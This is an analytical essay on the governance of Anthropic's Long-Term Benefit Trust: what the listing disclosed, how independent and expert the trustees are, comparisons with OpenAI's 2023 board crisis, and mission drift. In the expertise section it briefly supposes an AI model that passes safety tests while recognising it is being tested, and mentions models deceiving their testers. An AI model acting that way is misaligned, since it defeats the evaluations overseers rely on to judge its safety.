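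Outsiders knew the trust agreement only from other people's descriptions. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman counted three public sources on the Trust in May 2024, including Anthropic's announcement (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*) and an article by its lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The lawyers wrote that trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission. One reader wondered whether this obliged the trustees to see that Anthropic made money, a question only the agreement could settle. loops pointed out that the agreement might also contain unpublished rules about who can become a trustee, and that the Trust had no duty to file anything publicly.

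The voting agreement is the most obscure of the four. The charter exempts the Trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement" from its rules on transferring stock, which implies that the Trust is a party to the agreement. Another clause takes its definition of "Founders" from the agreement, so loops concluded that the agreement was already in force. Investors in private companies often sign such agreements, promising to vote for each other's chosen directors, so this one may have been harmless. But if the Trust had promised, for example, to elect only people the founders found acceptable, its majority on the board would have given it much less control than it appeared to.

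### What the listing made public

On October 22, fifteen weeks after Bernanke's appointment, Bilanz published a German version of the Wall Street Journal's report on the Trust. It called the Trust opaque, though the English original may use a different word. Anthropic had just been meeting public-market investors to gauge interest in its shares, while the rules of its controlling body were secret.

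That description of the rules was out of date four days later. According to Rijo, the S-1's 33 exhibits include the trust and founder agreements (Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2), five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's money, but Rijo doesn't report similar cuts in the trust agreement.

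Stein-Perlman asked in 2024 how large a majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. Anyone should now be able to look that up for free. But companies usually file the version of a governing document that will apply after the listing. If Anthropic did so, the exhibit may not show the terms in force when Bernanke joined or when the trustees chose their first directors.

Rijo's list of exhibits doesn't include a voting agreement, probably because such agreements normally end when a company goes public. The stockholders' agreement may also have replaced parts of it. If the voting agreement has ended, the Trust is no longer bound by anything it promised there, but outsiders may never learn whether a promise influenced its choice of Hastings or Narasimhan. The list also has no separate entry for the agreement that gives trustees access to the company's information, so its exact terms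 may still be private.

The filing revealed at least one important limit on the Trust. One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trustees nominate this director, or remove her without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. This is probably the "additional approval" that one of the Trust's seats needs.

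Suppose the designated seat is empty and the trustees nominate a safety researcher whom management dislikes. The committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can reject the nominee, and the employees then decide. If the employees vote no, the trustees have to start again. Until the seat is filled, the trustees have three of the six directors, and Dario Amodei can break most ties. The committee therefore matters more to the Trust than it would if the trustees filled all four seats alone.

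The rule may also be what Mowshowitz meant when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, they may have power over only one seat, which is much less than the power to abolish the Trust. That seat can still determine whether the trustees' own choices make up a majority of the board.

Rijo also found in the exhibits that employees lose their Class E stock, and the votes that come with it, if they go to work for a competitor. A researcher who quits in protest and joins another AI company therefore can't vote in any later dispute over the Trust.

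凤凰网 reported that the board still had one vacancy in late October, and that the Trust had one too. The board's empty seat was presumably the one Jay Kreps left in May.

The public documents do not always make clear who has authority over which decisions. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus explicitly requiring that decisions such as whether to release a risky model be left to the board. By contrast, OpenAI's public memorandum with California's attorney general explicitly authorises its safety committee to halt a release. OpenAI agreed to those terms while the attorney general was reviewing its restructuring.

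### What Anthropic must report as a listed company

Anthropic's new reporting duties apply to the company, and they cover the Trust's work mostly when it elects directors. US securities rules generally give a listed company four business days to report that a director has joined or left. If the trustees elect someone without a stockholders' meeting, Anthropic has to name the new director and describe any arrangement behind the choice. That should prevent a repeat of the confusion over who chose Chris Liddell.

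The rules would also require Anthropic to disclose a director's removal, though not always the reason for it. If a director resigned over a disagreement with the company about its operations or policies, and an executive knew this, Anthropic would have to describe the dispute and file any letter the director sent about it. Much the same would apply if a director were removed for cause. But if the trustees removed a director without cause, which is their most important power over directors, Anthropic would only have to report the removal and its date.

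Anthropic must also report changes to its charter and the results of stockholder votes. An employee vote on the designated director would probably count as a stockholder vote, because employees vote through a class of stock. Each year the company must list the holders of more than 5% of any class of voting stock. The Trust holds all of Class T, so the list would include the Trust.

These rules mostly don't cover the trustees. They are neither directors nor officers of Anthropic, so the company probably doesn't have to report promptly when one leaves, unless the departure amounts to a change of control. Nothing requires the Trust to publish its minutes, its advice or the number of meetings it holds.

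It is also unclear whether Anthropic must publish every future change to the trust agreement. The company filed the agreement under exhibit number 99, for additional exhibits, rather than 10, for material contracts. If an amendment shifted control of the company, Anthropic would find it hard to lawfully keep that from investors. A smaller change, such as a new rule on how trustees are chosen, might go unnoticed for longer.

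### What outsiders can see of the trustees' work

Appointments are the most visible part of the Trust's affairs. When the trustees chose the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, Anthropic published a summary of his career, a statement from him, and praise from Daniela Amodei and Neil Buddy Shah. Kahn reported that Shah cited Stubbs's experience of leading "large, complex, collaborative scientific endeavors". The announcement of Bernanke's appointment was similar.

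This explains why Stubbs and Bernanke are impressive, but not why the trustees chose them over anyone else. Anthropic did not say who had proposed either man, whether the vote was unanimous, or what it told the trustees when they consulted it. Trustees serve one-year terms, so Shah must have been re-elected at least twice since 2023, apparently without any announcement. A re-election would be a natural time for the Trust to report on what it did that year.

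Much less is public about the trustees' advice. Former employees could tell outsiders more, but some may have felt unable to. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of opaque governance and of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. It says the company backed off only after OpenAI was criticised for doing the same.

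The trustees now have a regular place to speak for themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years, so Anthropic is doing more than it has to.

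But the commentary takes up at most two pages, which is hardly enough for a full account of the trustees' advice over a year in which Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and prepared to go public. It also appears in a report the company wrote about itself, using measures of success it chose.

### What critics asked for, and what Anthropic did

Critics have mainly asked Anthropic to publish the agreements, and the Trust to explain its appointments and report on its activity. They have asked which decisions the trustees are consulted on and how they learn about them. On October 7, loops called on Anthropic to release the trust agreement and the voting agreement immediately, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI models. He guessed that both might come out with the listing and thought a delay of a month or two would be "not that bad". The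 trust agreement came out 19 days later.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered Stein-Perlman's request directly. The critics may have been right, but they had no leverage over the company. Anthropic kept the agreement private for three years and published it on the day it filed for its listing, so the listing almost certainly prompted the release. A company selling shares has to explain who controls it, and investors would have objected if the contract that decides most of the board had been missing.

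Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance after the filing, according to KSL. This is weak evidence of secrecy, since companies say very little while they are selling shares. Anthropic will have less excuse for silence now that its shares are trading.

### Is there a good case for privacy?

There are good reasons to keep the trustees' advice private. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous may want to say so before she is certain, and to change her mind if the engineers have a good answer. If she expected the Trust to publish every doubt, she might keep the weaker ones to herself. Some of what she reads could also help hackers or rival companies if published. Ordinary boards keep their discussions private for similar reasons.

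None of this justified hiding the trust agreement, which contains rules and no advice. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, has its own trust agreement on its website, along with later amendments and a version that incorporates them. The two bodies do very different jobs, but Meta's example shows that a technology company can publish a contract of this kind and keep operating as before, and Anthropic has now published its own.

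Privacy also prevents outsiders from telling active trustees from passive ones, so trustees get no credit for being active and no blame for being passive. Its defenders tend to overlook this drawback. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. She was talking about OpenAI, but the point applies at least as well to the Trust.

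The trustees could publish a good deal without exposing anyone's advice. They could say how many times they met, which major decisions the board consulted them on, whether they were refused information they asked for, and whether they objected to anything. They could release more sensitive material after a delay. Bernanke knows this method from the Federal Reserve, which publishes minutes three weeks after each interest-rate meeting and full transcripts after about five years. Five years is a long time in AI, but outsiders would learn far more from a summary released after one year than they know now.

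## Are the trustees independent and suited to the task?

Because outsiders see little of the trustees' work, they have to judge the Trust largely by who the trustees are. In its S-1, Anthropic described the Trust as independent, with trustees who have nothing to gain financially from the company and who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees seem independent of Anthropic's investors, but they are less clearly independent of its managers, who have a say in choosing them and hired one of them in August 2026. None of the four trustees in office that October had made a career in AI safety.

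### What the safeguards cover

Trustees own no Anthropic stock and take no share of its profits. They are paid only for their time, so they earn the same whether Anthropic releases a profitable model now or spends another six months testing it. By contrast, a director with 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price of $83, would lose $830,000 if a delay cut the share price by 10%.

This is probably the best of the safeguards, but it covers only the trustees' own money. Shah runs a global health charity, Fontaine runs a think tank, Bernanke is a fellow at another, and the newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, teaches at Harvard. All four institutions depend partly on donations, and Anthropic and its founders are about to give away a great deal. The company's new Public Benefit Fund will donate to philanthropic organisations, Kahn reported. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion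 at the offer price. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth roughly another $110 billion.

Few people who run a nonprofit would want to alienate donors that large. A ban on owning stock doesn't limit gifts to a trustee's employer, though the trust agreement may limit them.

One-year terms let the trustees replace a colleague who stops doing the work or turns out to be a bad choice. But they can also decline to re-elect a trustee who objects too often, and outsiders would see only that her term had ended. Institutions that most need independence usually have long terms. Federal Reserve governors can serve for 14 years, partly so that presidents can't easily pressure them.

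The sitting trustees elect new ones, which prevents investors or founders from voting in their friends. But if the trustees share a blind spot, they can keep choosing people who have it too.

### The company's part in choosing trustees

The trustees consult Anthropic before they elect a new trustee. Some consultation is sensible, since the company can warn them if a candidate has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust's internal rules are meant to balance the trustees' independence with a close working relationship with the company.

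But consultation can easily become an informal veto. The trustees depend on managers for information, so they might hesitate to elect someone Daniela Amodei said she couldn't work with.

Candidates meet the founders. When Fontaine joined in June 2025, he said that his "conversations with Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had shown him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously. Any careful candidate would want such conversations before accepting, but they also gave the founders a chance to assess him.

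Nobody has reported that Anthropic turned a candidate down, but the trustees may have avoided proposing anyone they expected the company to dislike. None of the four people the trustees have elected was known as a critic of Anthropic.

Shah may have more influence over the choices than the company does. He is the only trustee who has served since 2023, so he alone could have taken part in every election of a trustee or director. When the Trust had three members in September 2026, if a simple majority was enough, he needed only one other trustee to agree with him.

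### From trustee to Anthropic executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026. He planned to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. On July 9, Anthropic listed him among the trustees Bernanke was joining. On August 4, the company announced that he would be its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments.

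In *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Reuters), Dastin added that Cuéllar would report to Daniela Amodei. A spokesperson described Cuéllar as a consensus builder with wide government experience and expertise in AI. Anthropic had good reason to want such a person, given its disputes that year with the Pentagon and the White House.

Anthropic said little about his place on the Trust, only that he had stepped down to join the company and that the Trust would choose a successor "under its normal process". The company did not mention a cooling-off period, a required wait before an overseer can work for the organisation they oversaw. If the Trust had such a rule, either the wait was less than four weeks or the Trust made an exception for him.

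Anthropic also did not say when the job talks began, or whether Cuéllar stayed out of the Trust's business during them. In his six months, the trustees elected Vas Narasimhan, and probably Chris Liddell, to the board and Bernanke to the Trust. If the talks began in late July, he made all these choices before the company approached him, but if they began in June, he helped choose Bernanke while negotiating with the managers the Trust is supposed to check.

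The August coverage was mostly about Washington. Dastin quoted only one outsider, Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar who founded the conservative think tank American Compass. Cass expected Cuéllar to be "open-minded" about the administration's positions.

Critics of the Trust could have made more of the move. The ban on owning stock applies only to current trustees. An executive job at Anthropic almost certainly pays far more than a trustee's fee, probably partly in stock, and the managers who offer such jobs are the ones whose decisions the trustees review. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to avoid arguing with them. Even an honest trustee in that position might give the managers the benefit of the doubt a little more often, and nobody, perhaps including her, would notice.

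There is no evidence that Cuéllar did this. His plans in January suggest that he expected to be at Stanford, and he no longer has a vote on the Trust. None of the other four people who have left the Trust went to work for Anthropic. The prospect of a job probably matters little to Bernanke, who is 72 and has already run the Federal Reserve. But every future trustee will know that the move is possible, and some will be at a stage of their career when it is tempting.

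The Trust could reduce the problem with a rule like the one for senior bank examiners in the United States, who generally have to wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they examined. A year's wait might have prevented Anthropic from making this hire when it badly needed help in Washington. A milder rule would place almost no burden on Anthropic. It would require trustees to disclose any job talks with the company at once and stay out of the Trust's decisions until the talks ended.

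### Stubbs, Harvard and the older ties

Stubbs had professional ties to Anthropic when he joined the Trust on October 21, though they were weaker than a job offer. Until that month, he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and he had helped its members get access to AI models, including Claude. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) also reported that his successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Cuéllar has sat on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, since 2019.

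None of this is improper. Stubbs was a customer's representative, and someone who uses Claude every day may know its faults better than most trustees do. But when The Harvard Crimson asked him for comment, he declined and directed all questions to Anthropic. Ideally, members of an independent body would not rely on the company they oversee to speak for them, though the Trust may simply have no press office.

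The first trustees had closer ties to Anthropic. Paul Christiano had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Lichtenberg noted that Shah is a former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, though he had stopped running it before Shah arrived. Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson all came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, or from charities close to it. Many of Anthropic's early employees and backers also came from the movement.

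Judged by their social ties, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs are more independent of the founders than the people they replaced. A trustee who has known the founders for years may find it hard to vote against them, but may also be better at telling when they are wrong.

### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people had served on the Trust by the end of October 2026.

| Trustee | Main background | Joined | Left | Reason given for leaving |
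| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with his work at RAND |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Development charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
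| Richard Fontaine | Defence and foreign policy | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving | |

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gives the reasons for the two earliest departures. Matheny's is reassuring, because he left to avoid potential conflicts between the Trust and RAND's policy work. Christiano left for a government body that tested AI models, a job he could hardly have combined with overseeing a company that made them.

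Less is known about why Bahl and Robinson left. Anthropic announced that they had "concluded their terms" without explaining why they did not serve another. As they left, Bahl said she had been impressed by how seriously the company's leaders took safety, and Robinson was glad that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Statements in a company announcement are weak evidence of what either thought in private, but nothing suggests that anyone forced them out.

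Going by these dates, the Trust has not had all five members since December 2023. It had only three for about two-thirds of the time between then and October 2026. Three people can do the job if they work hard, but each departure removes a third of the group, and each new member takes time to learn how the company works. When Anthropic filed its S-1, two of the four trustees had served less than four months.

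The trustee vacancies are harder to excuse than the empty board seats, because trustees have a lighter job than directors and the Trust has already attracted a Nobel laureate.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

Two of the first five trustees, Christiano and Matheny, had worked on the dangers of advanced technology. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback that most chatbots now use. Matheny had run a research agency for the US intelligence services before moving to RAND. Both had left the trust by April 2024, and the trustees have not elected a specialist in AI safety since.

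Cuéllar came closest, having co-led a California state working group on the most advanced AI models. The group's 2025 study informed SB 53, a state law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents. After he left, the trustees' backgrounds were in global health, defence policy and economics until Stubbs, a physicist, joined.

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. AI safety was still first in the S-1, although by then no trustee clearly had that expertise. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise.

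Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's staff report that a new model behaved well in every safety test but often seemed to realise it was being tested. A trustee with governance experience would rightly ask whether the staff had followed the company's policy and whether anyone had rushed them. A safety researcher would also ask whether the results could be trusted, since a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

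Such questions are likely to become more important. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is also right that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left, the trustees might have to decide, without the founders' technical knowledge, how far to let AI systems design their successors.

The trustees' defenders have two replies, the first being that AI's risks now extend well beyond the laboratory. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and that the Trust needed people who understood this. Anthropic made a similar case when Fontaine joined, writing that AI would change everything from global health to how democratic institutions work. The events of 2026 support this argument. Anthropic's worst public disputes that year were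 with the Pentagon and the White House, and a lawyer or a defence expert could probably help more with those than a machine learning specialist.

This is a good argument for adding other kinds of expertise, but it only weakly supports having no safety specialist. The Trust has five seats, and one has been empty for most of the Trust's history. The trustees could have kept all the expertise they have now and still elected someone like Christiano.

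The other reply is that trustees choose directors rather than judge experiments. A university's trustees can pick a good president without being able to grade a physics exam, and Anthropic employs plenty of people who understand the tests.

But the directors the trustees have chosen are not safety specialists either, not even Narasimhan and Liddell, whom KSL listed as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. So the trustees and their directors depend on the company's staff to assess safety claims. Trustees also need some knowledge of a field to recognise who is good at it. Without that knowledge, they are more likely to choose directors for their general reputation, which is roughly what they have done. Besides electing directors, the trustees advise on risks and have received reports on models before release.

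Stubbs partly fills the gap. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which surprised most physicists and required ruling out many possible errors in measurements of faint light. He was the first project scientist for what became the Rubin Observatory in Chile, and he is a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. According to Kahn, Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

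He has also written about how to keep research reproducible when a model can answer the same question differently each time, a problem close to AI testing. He is probably the most likely of the four trustees to notice when a safety test doesn't support the conclusion staff have drawn from it. But he hasn't spent years studying how AI models deceive their testers, and he would have to learn much of this on the job.

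The trustees may have found it hard to get more expertise without giving up some independence. Many of the people who know most about AI safety work for or hold stock in Anthropic or a rival, or rely on grants from donors close to Anthropic. Others work for governments that test or regulate it. Christiano and Matheny both left because of ties like these. A good candidate for the fifth seat might be a senior academic who studies AI safety, takes no money from AI companies and would promise not to work for one afterwards. Few people fit this description, but the trustees have only one seat to fill.

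## Do such structures hold when money and staff push against them?

Even independent, expert trustees could lose a fight with the company they oversee, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The Next Web based its doubts about the Trust on that case. The case is good evidence that staff and suppliers can defeat a board without having votes, but weaker evidence about the Trust, which has less power than OpenAI's board had and would probably use it more slowly.

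### How OpenAI's board lost

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors chose their own successors and, in Fried and Reiter's reading, had no duty to make money for investors. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Safety concerns were apparently part of the reason, but the directors didn't mention them in their announcement. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before everyone else.

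Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. They refused, and on November 19 they named a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and his colleagues for a new research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

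The threat was credible because Microsoft had the money and computers to continue the work, and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The employees also had a financial interest in the outcome. Thrive Capital, one of the investors lobbying for Altman, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The letter also weakened the board's best reason for holding out. When an executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That reasoning depends on the dangerous work ending with the company, but the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. On November 22, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

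The directors may have lost partly because they handled the dismissal badly and gave employees little reason to take their side. They might have kept more support if they had explained themselves and warned their main partner, though this would not have changed who owned the computers.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Investors put pressure on the nonprofit's control again a year later. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder but would no longer have control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on investors' profits.

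Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI's restructuring was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler", according to The FLAW's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. Some former employees thought it was more than a simplification, and urged a federal court to take the limits of the company's original nonprofit form seriously.

By then OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval OpenAI needed, insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge. Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints all its directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not profit. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release that the company's own risk thresholds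 would allow.

These powers are stronger on paper than anything the Trust has. Yet Altman and all but one of the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly oversee themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the new structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

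The nonprofit's directors had been ready to give up its legal control, but it kept that control because public officials had to approve the change. No attorney general has a comparable role in Anthropic's Trust.

### How Anthropic compares

| | OpenAI in November 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's directors, who ran the business themselves | The nonprofit chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four of seven, one of them subject to approval |
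| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board |
| Overseer's stake in profits | A claim on profits above the investors' cap | 26% of the company | None |
| Overseer's direct power over releases | Full | Veto through the safety committee | None |
| Largest partners' stakes | Microsoft, 49% | Microsoft, 27% | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4% |

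The trustees could dismiss Dario Amodei only through the directors they elect, which would take time and probably alert the company. Anthropic's investors and staff would then have more warning than Microsoft had. The delay might help the trustees explain themselves, but it would also give their opponents time to organise.

Amodei would also be in a better position to fight back than Altman was. Altman lost his board seat along with his job, and OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Amodei would keep his seat, because the trustees can't remove directors they didn't elect. His sister chairs the board, as Anthropic noted in its S-1. If all seven seats were full, Amodei abstained and one of the Trust's four directors sided with him, the vote would tie at 3 to 3 and he would keep his job. That director could face the kind of pressure that changed Sutskever's mind within three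 days.

Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and run their own AI laboratories, so either could hire a large group of its researchers. Anthropic's founders themselves left OpenAI to start a rival. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E votes, but a threat to leave can succeed before anyone leaves and loses a vote.

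But concern for safety could also turn some staff against management. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). We can't infer from one resignation how thousands of other employees would react in a crisis.

The subject of the dispute would matter too. OpenAI's employees rallied around a leader they knew, against directors who were strangers to most of them. They might have reacted differently if the board had kept Altman and delayed a model. The Trust's directors could delay a model without dismissing anyone, and Anthropic's safety staff might support them. The OpenAI case is therefore a better guide to what would happen if the directors dismissed Amodei than if they refused a release.

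### Does Anthropic need its investors less?

OpenAI depended heavily on one partner for cash and computing in 2023. Anthropic has several such partners and far more cash. Mowshowitz found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner estimates that it keeps about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. With roughly $250 billion, Anthropic could operate for quite a while if an investor refused to put in more money.

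But Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing, and expects it to need more. Its cash covers less than a third of that, and most of the rest presumably must come from sales. If the Trust's directors held back a model for six months, customers could go elsewhere while Anthropic still had to pay many of its bills. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market burning billions and asking investors for patience.

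Some of the companies Anthropic owes money to are also its investors and lenders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of stock in the private sale. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. That financing has conditions, so a long product delay could lose Anthropic money from Google as well as from customers.

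Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic, so they can't choose directors, but they could still use a contract or a job offer to put pressure on the board. Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board when it helped bring Sam Altman back by offering jobs to his staff.

### Can overseers do too much?

Most critics fear that the trustees will give in. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but they also warn against trustees who push too hard. Their examples are OpenAI and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

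When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and protected the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022, Unilever let the licensee sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes.

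Gioino reported that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for a large consumer health business that winter.

Later events are more relevant to the Trust because a new parent company emptied the board of independent directors with two rule changes, without abolishing it. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign the new parent's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees. The ousted directors are challenging the changes in court.

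Whoever can amend the Trust's agreement could do something similar. For example, a three-year limit that counted past service would remove Neil Buddy Shah, the only trustee who has served since the start. So the power to change small rules deserves as much attention as the power to abolish the Trust.

Fried and Reiter rely on only three companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their claim that OpenAI's board made the company less safe is plausible, since Sutskever and other safety-minded researchers later left, but some might have left anyway. Their best evidence may be that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, both started AI companies without giving outsiders this kind of power over investors.

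### Drift without a crisis

A company can also abandon its mission gradually, without anyone being dismissed. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder plans to run a company less responsibly and offers a high price for it. Each small stockholder knows their shares won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. If directors expect such a takeover, they run the company less responsibly themselves to keep the share price high and bidders away.

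The founders' control of the general vote mostly protects Anthropic from that kind of takeover. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, identifies another source of pressure in "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own a share of future profits. AI companies can't easily replace scarce researchers or giant data centres, so these groups can push for profit whatever the charter says about stockholders. OpenAI's crisis fits this theory well, and Anthropic created more superstakeholders when it sold shares to more of its suppliers.

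OpenAI's stated purpose has changed gradually. In 2015, OpenAI promised to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped that phrase in 2019, when it began taking investors' money, and in 2025 it removed from its mission a promise that its AI would be "safe". Fried thinks the 2025 change matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

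Competition also helped to weaken Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026. The company said it would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in, but will not carry out the rest of its plan for "Pacing the Frontier" unless the whole industry does. If Anthropic slows down only when its rivals do, the Trust has less to protect, though waiting for rivals may be sensible because a pause by one company could hand the lead to a less careful one.

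In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded from OpenAI's crisis that good corporate governance could help for a while but "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). He thought that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to shut it down, and he wanted governments to take over managing such risks.

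John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman defended the Trust on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and disclosed that they had helped design and draft it as Anthropic's outside counsel. They reported that the founders believed safety and commercial success "go hand in hand", because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If that is usually true, money and mission will seldom conflict, and the Trust will seldom face much pressure.

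The lawyers' article came out in October 2023, about three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so it could not address the objection that critics now raise most often. But the lawyers made fairly modest claims for the Trust. They and Tallarita could both be right, because a structure can improve ordinary decisions and still fail in a catastrophe.

Supporters of this kind of oversight sometimes point to successful companies that foundations or trusts control, such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue that these examples don't help much, because both owners need their companies to make money. Hershey's trust uses the profits to fund a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation uses them to fund medical research. Neither has to ask its company to give up a very profitable product for the good of the world, which is the hardest thing the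 Trust might have to do.

In 2025, the law professors Fan and Nguyen proposed changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. A legal requirement would address a weakness of any voluntary structure, which is that rivals can take the business that a careful company turns down. It would not by itself give the committee members enough staff or courage to say no.

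### Who can sue if Anthropic neglects its mission?

If pressure does defeat the trustees, the public can't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and the public interest. Under Delaware law, the directors owe the duty to balance the two only to the company and its stockholders. Someone harmed by a dangerous model might still sue over the injury itself.

Stockholders in a private company can sue over the balance if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, that was about $19 billion of stock, and even a co-founder with slightly less than 2% would have needed other stockholders to join the suit. Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 22,500 shares at $88.91 each.

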